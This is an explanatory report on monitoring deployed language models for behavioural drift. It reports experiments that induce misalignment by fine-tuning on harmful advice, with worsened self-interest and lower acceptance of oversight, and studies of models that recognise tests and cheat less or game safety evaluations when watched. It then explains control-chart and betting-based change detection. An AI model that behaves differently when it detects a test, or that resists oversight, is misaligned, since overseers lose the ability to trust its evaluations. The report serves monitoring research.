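| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The 1.2-point drop at 75% harmful with reasoning on is well within the noise. Medical advice followed the same pattern as self-interest. On questions outside the training data, the 75% copy gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off.

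A little reasoning made most of the difference. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), often mid-thought, the drop at 75% harmful shrank from 21 points to 5. Even meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to help somewhat, though that result is less certain.

Kaplan considers several explanations for the gap. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Some of the gap is a ceiling effect, because reasoning pushes every copy toward 100%, but that can't account for 30 points. He found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then hiding it, since bad reasoning followed by an acceptable answer made up less than 2% of replies.

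A monitor should run the probes in every configuration that customers use. Running them with reasoning off is worthwhile even if no customer turns it off, because it can reveal a change in the weights that might affect behavior later. But a change that appears only with reasoning off isn't behavioral drift if every customer has reasoning on and gets the same answers as before. In that case, the right response is probably to investigate the last round of training and leave the service alone.

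These numbers come from two small open models, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately. He did not test a provider's update, a closed model or a model working as an agent. He did only one training run for most doses, and when reasoning was on, he measured the harmful copies on different server instances from the reference copy, which adds some noise. The 30-point gap shows that a setting can hide a large change, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in the much larger models that most people use.

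### One score for many traits

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies. With reasoning on, he compared the original Qwen with a copy trained only on harmful advice. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline.

If one of seven equally weighted traits falls by 14 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only 2. If one trait gets worse while another improves, the average may not change at all. A monitor that reports only the average will miss the kind of drift that a narrow round of retraining seems to produce.

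The 18-point drop was probably an overestimate, because when someone picks out the trait that moved most, part of the movement is usually luck. To guard against this, Kaplan wrote new stems for self-interest and tested again, and the drop was 12 points.

Reporting each trait separately makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor tests seven unchanged traits, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each trait, which takes more questions. Richter and colleagues' method can also combine several scores in one bet without averaging them, but it then allows only a single tolerance for all the behaviors together. Few people would tolerate as much change in a model's willingness to help with a crime as in its politeness.

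### Readings from inside the model

Traits also show up in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes persona vectors, which researchers can extract using only a plain-language description of a trait. They collect activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a monitor can track how far the model moves along it.

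Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven such directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved in each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and flagged any predicted rate above 6%.

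On training data that was new to the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous snapshots and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 dangerous snapshots and flagged 64 safe ones. The monitor gave little advance warning, though. In 24 runs that turned dangerous, it raised the flag before the behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same snapshot in 16 and afterward in four. It is mainly useful as a first check that takes little compute and that a developer can use to decide when to run a full set of behavioral tests.

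Harmful shifts in a model's activations are hard to tell from harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues trained matching copies of models on dangerous and on sensible advice about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible advice moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, so distance alone was a poor measure of harm, but the pattern across the seven traits did distinguish the two.

Kaplan ran the same code on his own models. With 75% harmful training data, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100% harmful data, although its answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct advice had already shifted the reading about twice as much as the harmful content then did, without making the model's behavior more self-interested. Such readings are therefore good evidence that the weights have changed, but on their own they give little reason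 for concern.

This kind of monitor also has to be recalibrated as models change. When Nghiem and colleagues applied theirs without changes to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous snapshot. After they refitted it to that model's training runs, it missed 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the training began. A developer that replaces its model every few months would have to keep producing new examples of known good and bad behavior to refit the monitor.

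### When the model recognizes the test

A model's answers to a probe set are a good guide to how it treats customers only if it doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the effect of recognizing a test changes from one model version to the next, so it can distort measurements of drift. Kaplan argues that a flawed judge does little harm if its flaws are the same before and after a change, because they cancel out in the comparison. The effect of recognizing a test would cancel in the same way if it stayed constant between versions.

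peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with one extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
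| Without the extra line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the extra line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

A monitor would have recorded twice as much improvement with the line as without it. Some of the apparent improvement in the bottom row is a stronger reaction to being tested. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It is still a clear example of how a change in test recognition can look like a change in character.

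Models also seem to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic examined its models' activations during its own behavioral audits, and cheema (2026) collected the figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The activations linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. A drift monitor would need that estimate. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

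Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested is a poor way to measure how often it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the think tank IAPS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests but disclosed more often.

Two AI judges rated Kaplan's own probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. He found no sign that this shaped his results. The stems that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than the others, and the condition in which Qwen mentioned testing most often, on 75% of probes, showed no drift. This is reassuring about accidental drift in small models, but it is weak evidence about a large model that recognizes a test without saying so and acts on that.

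In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This fits with peralice's finding, since the extra line there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

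Always subtracting a few points to correct for good behavior on tests would therefore sometimes make the error worse. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, and an operator with access to live traffic could do the same for drift. If the probe answers shift after an update but replies to similar live requests do not, one of the first explanations to check is a change in how well the model recognizes tests.

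Customers without live data from other users have fewer options, but they can choose their questions carefully. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for measuring both how reliably a model recognizes tests and how easy a particular benchmark is to recognize. Kaplan recommends drawing probes unpredictably from real use, but a fixed probe set has to keep the same questions for the answers to be comparable. A fixed set also becomes easier to recognize if its questions leak into training data. A monitor can combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed core and adding new questions each time, provided the old version of the model is still available to answer the new questions too.

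## How control charts detect a change

The betting test that Richter and colleagues designed compares one version of a model with another. An operator who monitors a deployed model every day doesn't know whether or when its behavior will change, and has to decide after each measurement whether to raise an alarm. Factories have used control charts to make this decision since the 1920s.

Suppose a company sends 2,000 probes a day to a model that normally refuses 2% of them, or 40. An unannounced update then raises the rate to 2.5%, or 50 refusals a day. Assume for now that every probe is equally likely to be refused and that the answers are independent.

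The usual measure of a control chart's performance is its average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed, since any alarm is then false, and short after a real change. Wider control limits make false alarms rarer but delay real ones, so a fair comparison of two charts needs the average run length both with and without a change.

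### Shewhart's chart

Shewhart's chart compares each day's refusal rate with two limits:

p₀ ± 3σ, where σ = √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here p₀ is the baseline rate, n is the number of probes a day, and σ is the standard error of one day's rate. With a baseline of 2% and 2,000 probes a day, σ is 0.313 percentage points and the limits are 1.06% and 2.94%. The chart therefore raises an alarm on any day with 59 or more refusals, or with 21 or fewer.

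If the chance of an alarm on any one day is q, the average run length is 1 ÷ q days. While the true rate is still 2%, q is 0.33% by the exact binomial calculation, or one false alarm about every 300 days. Textbooks usually give 370 because they approximate the counts with a bell curve, which slightly understates the chance of a very high count. Once the rate is 2.5%, q rises to 11.4% and the chart takes 8.8 days on average to raise an alarm, or 9.6 by the bell curve. Half the time the alarm comes within six days, but about 9% of the time it takes more than 20.

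The chart is slow because it evaluates each day's count separately. Ten days in a row with 52 refusals each would never trigger it, even though the total of 520 is about six standard errors above the normal 400. Engineers sometimes add rules about runs of points on the same side of the center line, but according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, such rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

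### The exponentially weighted moving average

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average that gives recent days the most weight. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces the method to a 1959 paper by S. W. Roberts. The average on day t is

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

where xₜ is that day's refusal rate, zₜ₋₁ is the previous day's average, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The average starts at the baseline, so z₀ = p₀. With λ = 0.2, today's rate counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16% and the day before's for 12.8%. The limits are

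p₀ ± Lσ√( λ ÷ (2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

where L plays the same role as the 3 in Shewhart's limits. An average fluctuates less than a single day's rate, so these limits are narrower. The term in square brackets tightens them further for the first week or two, when the average has had little time to wander from its starting point.

With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, a common pairing, the limits in the example settle at 1.69% and 2.31%. If the model then refuses exactly 2.5% every day, the average rises from 2% to 2.10%, 2.18%, 2.24%, 2.30% and 2.34%, and crosses the upper limit on the fifth day. With λ = 1, the chart is the same as Shewhart's.

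### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It first converts each day's rate into standard errors above or below the baseline, yₜ = (xₜ − p₀) ÷ σ, and then keeps two running totals:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

C⁺ accumulates evidence of an increase and C⁻ evidence of a decrease. Both start at zero and can't fall below it. Each day the chart subtracts the allowance k from both totals so ordinary fluctuations don't build up. It raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold h. A standard choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

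The allowance is 3.1 refusals and the threshold is 31.3. Each day, C⁺ changes by the number of refusals minus 43.1. At the normal rate of 40 a day, it tends to fall by about 3 a day, so it stays near zero. At 50 a day, it rises by 6.9 a day, to about 7, 14, 21, 27 and 34, and crosses the threshold on the fifth day. Allowing for chance, detection takes about 5.3 days on average. When nothing has changed, the bell-curve calculation gives an average run length of 465 days. In this example, the CUSUM detects the change several days sooner than Shewhart's chart and raises fewer false alarms.

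The CUSUM also estimates when the change began and how large it is, which helps an investigator searching a change log. A reasonable guess is that the change began the day after the total was last zero. In the example, the total grew by 34.3 over five days, or 6.9 a day. Adding 6.9 to 43.1 gives 50 refusals a day, which is the true new rate.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends an allowance of half the size of the change that the operator wants to detect, because the chart then has the shortest average delay for that change of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. The rise from 2% to 2.5% is 1.6 standard errors, so the ideal allowance is 0.8. Using it, with the threshold lowered to keep false alarms equally rare, would shorten the delay by only about half a day. An operator therefore doesn't need to guess the size of a future change very accurately.

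After a rollback or another repair, an operator may want the chart to be more sensitive in case the repair failed. One method is to restart both totals at half the threshold instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that the chart then detects a change of one standard error in an average of 6.4 measurements instead of 10.4, while the average number of measurements before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

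### Which chart suits which change

The table converts the run lengths in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* to the refusal example. The EWMA and CUSUM use the settings given above.

| New refusal rate | Change in standard errors | Shewhart (days) | EWMA (days) | CUSUM (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 2.16% | 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 2.31% | 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
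| 2.63% | 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 2.94% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.25% | 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The EWMA and CUSUM detect small changes much faster than Shewhart's chart, which is slightly faster for large ones. According to JMP, the crossover is at about 2.5 standard errors, or a refusal rate of 2.8% in the example. Some engineers run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together, while others use an EWMA with a larger weight. With λ = 0.4 and false alarms as rare as on Shewhart's chart, an EWMA takes 12.7 days to detect a change of one standard error and 1.4 days to detect a change of four.

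These run lengths assume that the daily scatter stays the same after the change. Refusal counts scatter more as the rate rises, so very high days come sooner than the standard tables predict. At a refusal rate of 2.5%, Shewhart's chart takes about 9 days to signal, compared with about 12 if the scatter stayed the same. The CUSUM result barely depends on this assumption.

The EWMA and CUSUM are the natural choice for behavioral drift because drift is by definition a lasting change. If a search outage causes 64 refusals on a single day and the model then recovers, Shewhart's chart will raise an alarm. The other two usually won't, because one such day moves the EWMA only to about 2.24% and adds only 21 to the CUSUM. An operator who also wants to know about outages needs Shewhart's chart as well.

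### What breaks the calculation

Suppose the company writes new questions every day and asks each one in several paraphrases. If the answers are as strongly correlated as in some of Kaplan's comparisons, the variance triples and the true standard error is 1.7 times what the formula gives. Limits set at three standard errors from the baseline are then only 1.7 true standard errors away, and Shewhart's chart raises a false alarm about every 12 days. Widening the limits fixes this, but Shewhart's chart then takes about a month to detect the rise to 2.5%, and the CUSUM takes about 12 days.

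In live traffic, the same users return repeatedly with similar requests. *RAW* (2026), a method for measuring how refusals affect users, therefore groups the data by user when calculating standard errors.

**Day-to-day variation.** The formula for σ assumes that the underlying refusal rate is exactly 2% every day, so it covers only chance variation in a sample of 2,000 answers. But the rate may also vary for harmless reasons, such as which servers handle the probes. If it typically varies by 0.3 percentage points from day to day, Shewhart's chart gives a false alarm about every 33 days.

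Collecting more data makes this worse. With 20,000 probes a day, the formula narrows the limits to 1.7% and 2.3%, but the underlying rate varies as much as before, so a false alarm comes about every three days. The solution is to treat each day's rate as a single measurement and calculate σ from how much the daily rates varied during a normal period. This requires a stable period, which live traffic may not provide. In the chat logs that *RAW* used, the overall refusal rate tripled during data collection. Adjusting for a changing mix of requests is similar to how hospital charts adjust for how sick the patients are.

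Shewhart charts work poorly for very rare behaviors. Suppose a behavior normally appears in one reply in 10,000. A day's 2,000 probes will contain 0.2 cases on average, and the chart's upper limit is 1.5 cases, so two cases in a day trigger an alarm. That happens by chance about every 57 days. If the operator waits for three cases instead, false alarms come only about every 870 days, but the chart takes about 126 days to detect a doubling of the rate. Cases come in whole numbers, so there is no threshold between these two. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never detect a drop in the rate. For rare behaviors, it works better to count the replies between one case and the next, or to run a CUSUM designed for small counts.

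**An inaccurate baseline.** SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* points out that published run lengths assume a known baseline, which users rarely have. The CUSUM is especially sensitive to this because it adds up small errors day after day. In JMP's table, if the true average is a quarter of a standard error away from the recorded baseline, the CUSUM's run length falls from 465 to 139, and Shewhart's from 370 to 281. In the refusal example, that is an error of 0.08 percentage points. A baseline built from 16 days of probes would be off by at least this much about a third of the time. The length of the reference period therefore matters as much as the choice of chart.

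Even when every assumption holds, most false alarms come sooner than the average waiting time. SigmaXL simulated a CUSUM with an average run length of about 370 measurements when nothing had changed, and half of the false alarms came within 255. A false alarm in the first month therefore doesn't prove that the operator set the limits wrongly.

### Betting against the baseline

A control chart's run length holds only for the checking schedule and probability distribution used to calculate it. An operator who starts checking every hour, or who switches from tracking refusals to tracking a score with an unknown distribution, has to work out new limits. Sequential tests based on betting can give guarantees that don't depend on how often the operator checks.

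In the refusal example, imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets on every probe that the refusal rate is 2.5% and not 2%. A refusal multiplies her money by 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25. Any other answer multiplies it by 97.5 ÷ 98, or about 0.995. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × 0.995 = 1

so she can't expect to make money. By Ville's theorem, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, as in Richter and colleagues' test. If the rate has risen to 2.5%, her money grows quickly. A day with 50 refusals multiplies it by about 3.3.

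For long-term monitoring, a single bettor has a serious weakness. A normal day with 40 refusals cuts her money to a third. If the update comes after a month of normal days, she has almost nothing left and needs about four weeks of winnings to get back to $1.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor with a fresh $1 at every step. In the example, a new one starts each day. The monitor tracks the total wealth of all the bettors, M. If g is the factor by which that day's answers multiply everyone's money, then

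Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × gₜ

When nothing has changed, the bettors' total can't on average exceed the money put in, which is one dollar for each day so far. So if the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches $370, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 370 days. On normal days the total stays around 50 cents. After the rise to 2.5%, successive days with 50 refusals take it to about $5, $19, $66, $218 and $715, so the alarm comes on the fifth day, as it did with the CUSUM. The two methods are closely related, since tracking the richest bettor's wealth instead of the total gives a betting version of Page's chart.

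E-detectors have an advantage over the CUSUM when the operator knows less about the measurements. Shin and colleagues show how to monitor the average of any score with fixed bounds, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1, without knowing its distribution or assuming that the scores are independent. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods for many such problems with a proven limit on how often false alarms occur.

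This is a weaker guarantee than Ville's theorem gives for a single bettor. A monitor with an average run length of 370 days will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas Ville's theorem limits the chance that a false alarm ever happens. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods with the stricter guarantee often take longer to detect a real change. For a model that stays in service for years, an occasional false alarm is probably better than slower detection.

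Betting doesn't correct a wrong baseline either. If the refusal rate varies from day to day for harmless reasons, the bettors gain more on the high days than they lose on the low ones, so their winnings can grow large even though nothing lasting has changed.

### Letting the monitor choose what to measure

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) removes this requirement. Its monitor works on streams of text or images and learns which features to bet on as it runs.

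Before each new item arrives, a program looks through the earlier ones and guesses when the stream changed and how. It turns the guess into a score, f, that should be higher for items after the change than before it. When the new item X arrives, the return on the bet is

r = f(X) − the average of f over the calibration set

The calibration set is a collection of items recorded while the system was behaving normally. The total wealth is then updated much as before:

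Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λrₜ)

In this formula, λ is the size of the bet, which Zhou and colleagues fixed at 0.5. The program has to choose f before it reads the new item and without using the calibration set, so if nothing has changed, new items score about the same on average as calibration items, whichever f it chooses.

The calibration average is an estimate, so the guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. In simulations, however, 30 calibration items were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. With 10 items, the average run length fell below its target only when that target was 10,000.

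Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing f. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. In another, the language model GPT-4.1 mini proposed yes-or-no questions about the items, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the wealth of these two. They compared these methods with monitors that tested for a change in a direction fixed beforehand.

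| Data | What changed | Fastest of the learning monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe, with doctors' edits | The vendor updated its model | Ensemble and embeddings |

The learning monitors generally detected the changes faster than the fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. On the reviews, they even beat a fixed monitor that was given a written description of the right topic, so describing a change in words evidently doesn't guarantee measuring it well.

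The clinical notes are the closest of the three to drift in a deployed model. They came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days before and 60 days after an update in February 2026. The vendor gave the date of the update but did not say what had changed. Many of the language model's proposed questions were about unnecessary material in the drafts or its removal by doctors. On average, the answer to these questions was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts were better organized and contained less irrelevant information, so the monitor had correctly detected an improvement. The hospital's AI team found the questions more useful than an unexplained alarm because they indicated what had changed.

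These tests don't show how well the method would work on subtle drift, because the changes to the reviews and photographs were far larger than, for example, a rise in refusals from 2% to 2.5%. Zhou and colleagues also built their streams by drawing items at random from before and after each change, which removes most of the correlation that a real stream would have. They measured false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs, but not on unchanged clinical notes. For the monitors that used a language model, they inferred from the way the code works that false alarms were controlled, but did not test this.

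The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, or a change in that model may look like a change in the stream. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider could switch the model without notice. Running the monitor on one stream of clinical notes cost about $14 in model fees, so the expense is unlikely to deter a hospital.

### Monitoring conversations and single replies

Xie gives a general form that covers all these methods. The operator reduces each interaction to a score Z, such as whether the model refused or whether a user corrected it. The alarm comes at

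τ = the first time t at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

where W is a summary of the scores so far and b is a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. W could be the latest deviation from the baseline, a weighted average, a cumulative sum or a bettor's wealth.

Xie's main addition is to account for dependence within a conversation, where people choose their next request in light of the last reply. The baseline should therefore describe how the model normally responds given the preceding conversation, which is much harder to estimate than an overall refusal rate. Xie also argues that an alarm may undermine earlier claims about a system's reliability. If a company has found that answers marked "90% confident" are right 90% of the time, it may have to withdraw that figure after an alarm and measure again. The article is a proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show how well such monitors would perform.

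*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarm rules for drift within conversations that researchers developed on GPT-4o mini and then applied unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on another measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that were not drifting. Without special controls, the models' performance began to decline at the first turn, so no part of the conversation could serve as a clean baseline. Daily probes in fresh sessions avoid this problem, but these poor results are a good reason to calibrate a chart separately for each model.

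*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the same mathematics within a single reply to detect when a model starts making claims that its source material doesn't support. This isn't behavioral drift, because the next reply starts afresh, but it is a demanding test of how quickly a CUSUM can detect a change in a language model's output.

Itkin used 2,700 replies from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Each detector received 33 measurements per token, including the probability the model had assigned to that token. The simpler detector, a logistic regression, classified each token separately, while the learned CUSUM was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. Itkin set the detectors to average one false alarm per 100 tokens of accurate text.

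The learned CUSUM raised an alarm after 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations it caught, compared with 31 for the simpler detector. But it caught only 24% to 30% of all hallucinations, while the simpler detector caught 31%. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the reply, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The setting also allowed frequent false alarms, roughly one per accurate reply, given that replies averaged about 120 tokens. Since a typical hallucinated passage lasted about 11 tokens, many alarms would come only as the passage was ending.

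About two-thirds of the gain in speed over the simpler detector came from better measurement. A more flexible detector that still evaluated each token separately needed 18 tokens to detect the change. Adding up evidence over time reduced this by 4.5 tokens.

Itkin also compared the results with a theoretical limit. For long run lengths, the shortest possible average delay is about

ln(γ) ÷ D

where γ is the average run length when nothing has changed and D is the average amount of evidence in each measurement after the change. With γ = 100 and an estimated D of 3.5, the limit is 1.3 tokens, so the learned CUSUM was about nine times slower than the ideal. Correlation made the delay hard to predict. The detector's scores for neighboring tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.94. A formula that ignored this predicted a delay of 6 tokens, the standard correction for it predicted about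 126, and the actual figure was 11.5.

For the refusal example, D is about 1.2 per day, and the same formula gives a limit of five to six days. The CUSUM already achieves this, so a more sophisticated chart would hardly help the company. Doubling the number of independent probes to 4,000 a day would double D and cut the delay to about three days.

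## Setting the baseline and deciding when to move it

The refusal example has mostly treated the model's normal rate, 2%, as known, but a real company has to estimate it from past data.

### Phase I and Phase II

Industrial engineers divide the work into two phases. In Phase I, they study a fixed set of past measurements and calculate control limits from it. In Phase II, they compare each new measurement with those limits. Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*, describe what Phase I involves:

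1. Collect measurements in time order, over a period long enough to include slow variation as well as fast.
2. Plot them and look for anything unusual.
3. Find out what caused the unusual results, and remove the ones with a special cause.
4. Use the remaining data to estimate the normal level and scatter, and set the limits.

Suppose the company with 2,000 probes a day collects 30 days of refusal rates. On day 12 a search outage pushed the rate to 4%, so the company leaves that day out. Day 19 was also high, but nobody can find a reason. It should stay in, because it may be ordinary variation, and discarding days only because they are high makes the limits too narrow. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) also warns that removing valid data biases the estimates.

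The procedure is partly circular, because the company needs limits to judge which days are unusual but has to exclude the unusual days to calculate the limits. In practice, engineers alternate between the two steps. They also need wider limits for reviewing past days than for daily monitoring, because checking many days at once makes it more likely that at least one will fall outside the limits by chance. In a perfectly stable record of 300 days, limits at three standard errors flag at least one day more than half the time.

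Zwetsloot and colleagues add a phase before Phase I and another after Phase II. Phase 0 is for deciding what to measure and checking that the measurements are reliable. Phase III is for maintenance, since a process can change until the old limits no longer describe its normal variation.

### How many measurements the limits need

The usual advice for factories was to base the limits on 20 to 40 samples of about five items each. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, tested such advice by simulation. In each of many runs, he drew a reference sample from a stable process, calculated limits from it, and counted how many further measurements it took to get a false alarm. The table gives his results for charts that plot one measurement at a time, as a chart of daily refusal rates does.

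| Measurements in the reference sample | Average run length with no change | Standard deviation of the run length | Average delay in detecting a change of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 | 91 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 | 60 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 | 47 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 | 45 |
| Limits known exactly | 370 | 370 | 44 |

The long averages in the top rows are misleading. A few charts with very wide limits go for years without a false alarm, which pulls up the average, while many other charts raise false alarms early.

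Two companies could monitor the same unchanged model, each with limits based on 30 daily readings and intended to give a false alarm about every 370 days. An estimate of scatter from 30 readings is typically off by about 13%. If one company's estimate is 13% too low and the other's is 13% too high, the first gets a false alarm about every 110 days and the second about every 1,400 days. The average of those two intervals is well above 370 days, but the first company has more than three times as many false alarms as it planned for. With 300 readings, typical errors in either direction would give intervals of about 250 and 560 days.

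Quesenberry recommended at least 300 individual measurements, although his charts needed around 2,000 to behave almost as if the limits were known. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) objects that even his recommendation is based on the average over many users, whereas each user has only one set of limits. Charts that monitor scatter often require several thousand measurements. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that no realistic amount of reference data makes a user confident that the false-alarm rate is close to its target.

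Setting a baseline for rare behaviors takes even more data. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) examines counts that are zero unusually often. In almost every case it covers, the charts needed more than 1,000 reference observations, and in some cases 5,000 were not enough. At one count a day, collecting 1,000 observations would take almost three years.

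A company with less data can widen its limits to allow for the uncertainty. One approach, favored by Does and colleagues, is to choose a minimum run length and a small probability of falling short of it. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) shows how to set such limits by repeatedly drawing artificial samples from the reference data and measuring how much the resulting limits vary. The method also works for charts that first adjust for other factors, such as a changing mix of requests.

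Suppose the company wants to be 90% sure of averaging at least 370 days between false alarms. With 30 days of reference data, it has to widen its limits from 3 standard errors to about 3.7. If its estimates happen to be accurate and the daily scatter stays the same, Shewhart's chart then takes about 56 days to detect the rise from 2% to 2.5%, compared with 12 at the usual limits. With 300 days of data, limits of about 3.2 are enough and the delay is about 17 days. According to Does and colleagues, the adjustment slows EWMA charts only marginally, which is another reason to prefer them for detecting drift.

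A language model can answer 100,000 probes in an afternoon, but those answers don't show how its refusal rate varies from day to day. To estimate that, the company needs readings from many days, and 300 days is longer than many versions stay in service. OpenAI, for instance, released a successor to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 after about three months. Hourly readings would reach 300 in under two weeks, but neighboring hours resemble each other, so those readings would provide less information than 300 independent ones. For most deployed models, wider limits are therefore more realistic than a reference period long enough to make them unnecessary.

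### What counts as normal for a model

The company also has to decide which model, used by whom and under what conditions, its baseline describes.

During Phase I, the company should request the model by its exact name so that a scheduled upgrade doesn't change the version partway through. It should also record the system prompt, the tools and, where known, the platform that served each request, because answers can change without a new version, as Claude's did when Anthropic had infrastructure bugs.

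In Kaplan's tests, Qwen gave acceptable answers on self-interest about 95% of the time with reasoning on and about 85% with it off. For a service where a fifth of requests have reasoning off, a combined baseline would be about 93%. If that share rises to two-fifths, the combined figure falls to about 91%, even though the model's behavior in each setting has not changed. Keeping a separate baseline for each setting avoids this problem.

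When several machines do the same job, Jones-Farmer and colleagues advise sampling each one separately rather than sampling their mixed output. An operator can likewise chart a model's behavior separately for each server platform. Anthropic's routing error barely affected Amazon's service, so a single chart for all platforms would have made the problem look smaller, and a chart for Amazon alone would not have shown it.

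A baseline recorded from Monday to Friday is a poor guide to behavior on weekends, and one recorded in June is a poor guide to flu season. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, gives an example from ordinary computer security. A healthcare worker might use a system several times in three months and then not return for six months or a year. A monitor with only three months of data would flag the return as suspicious.

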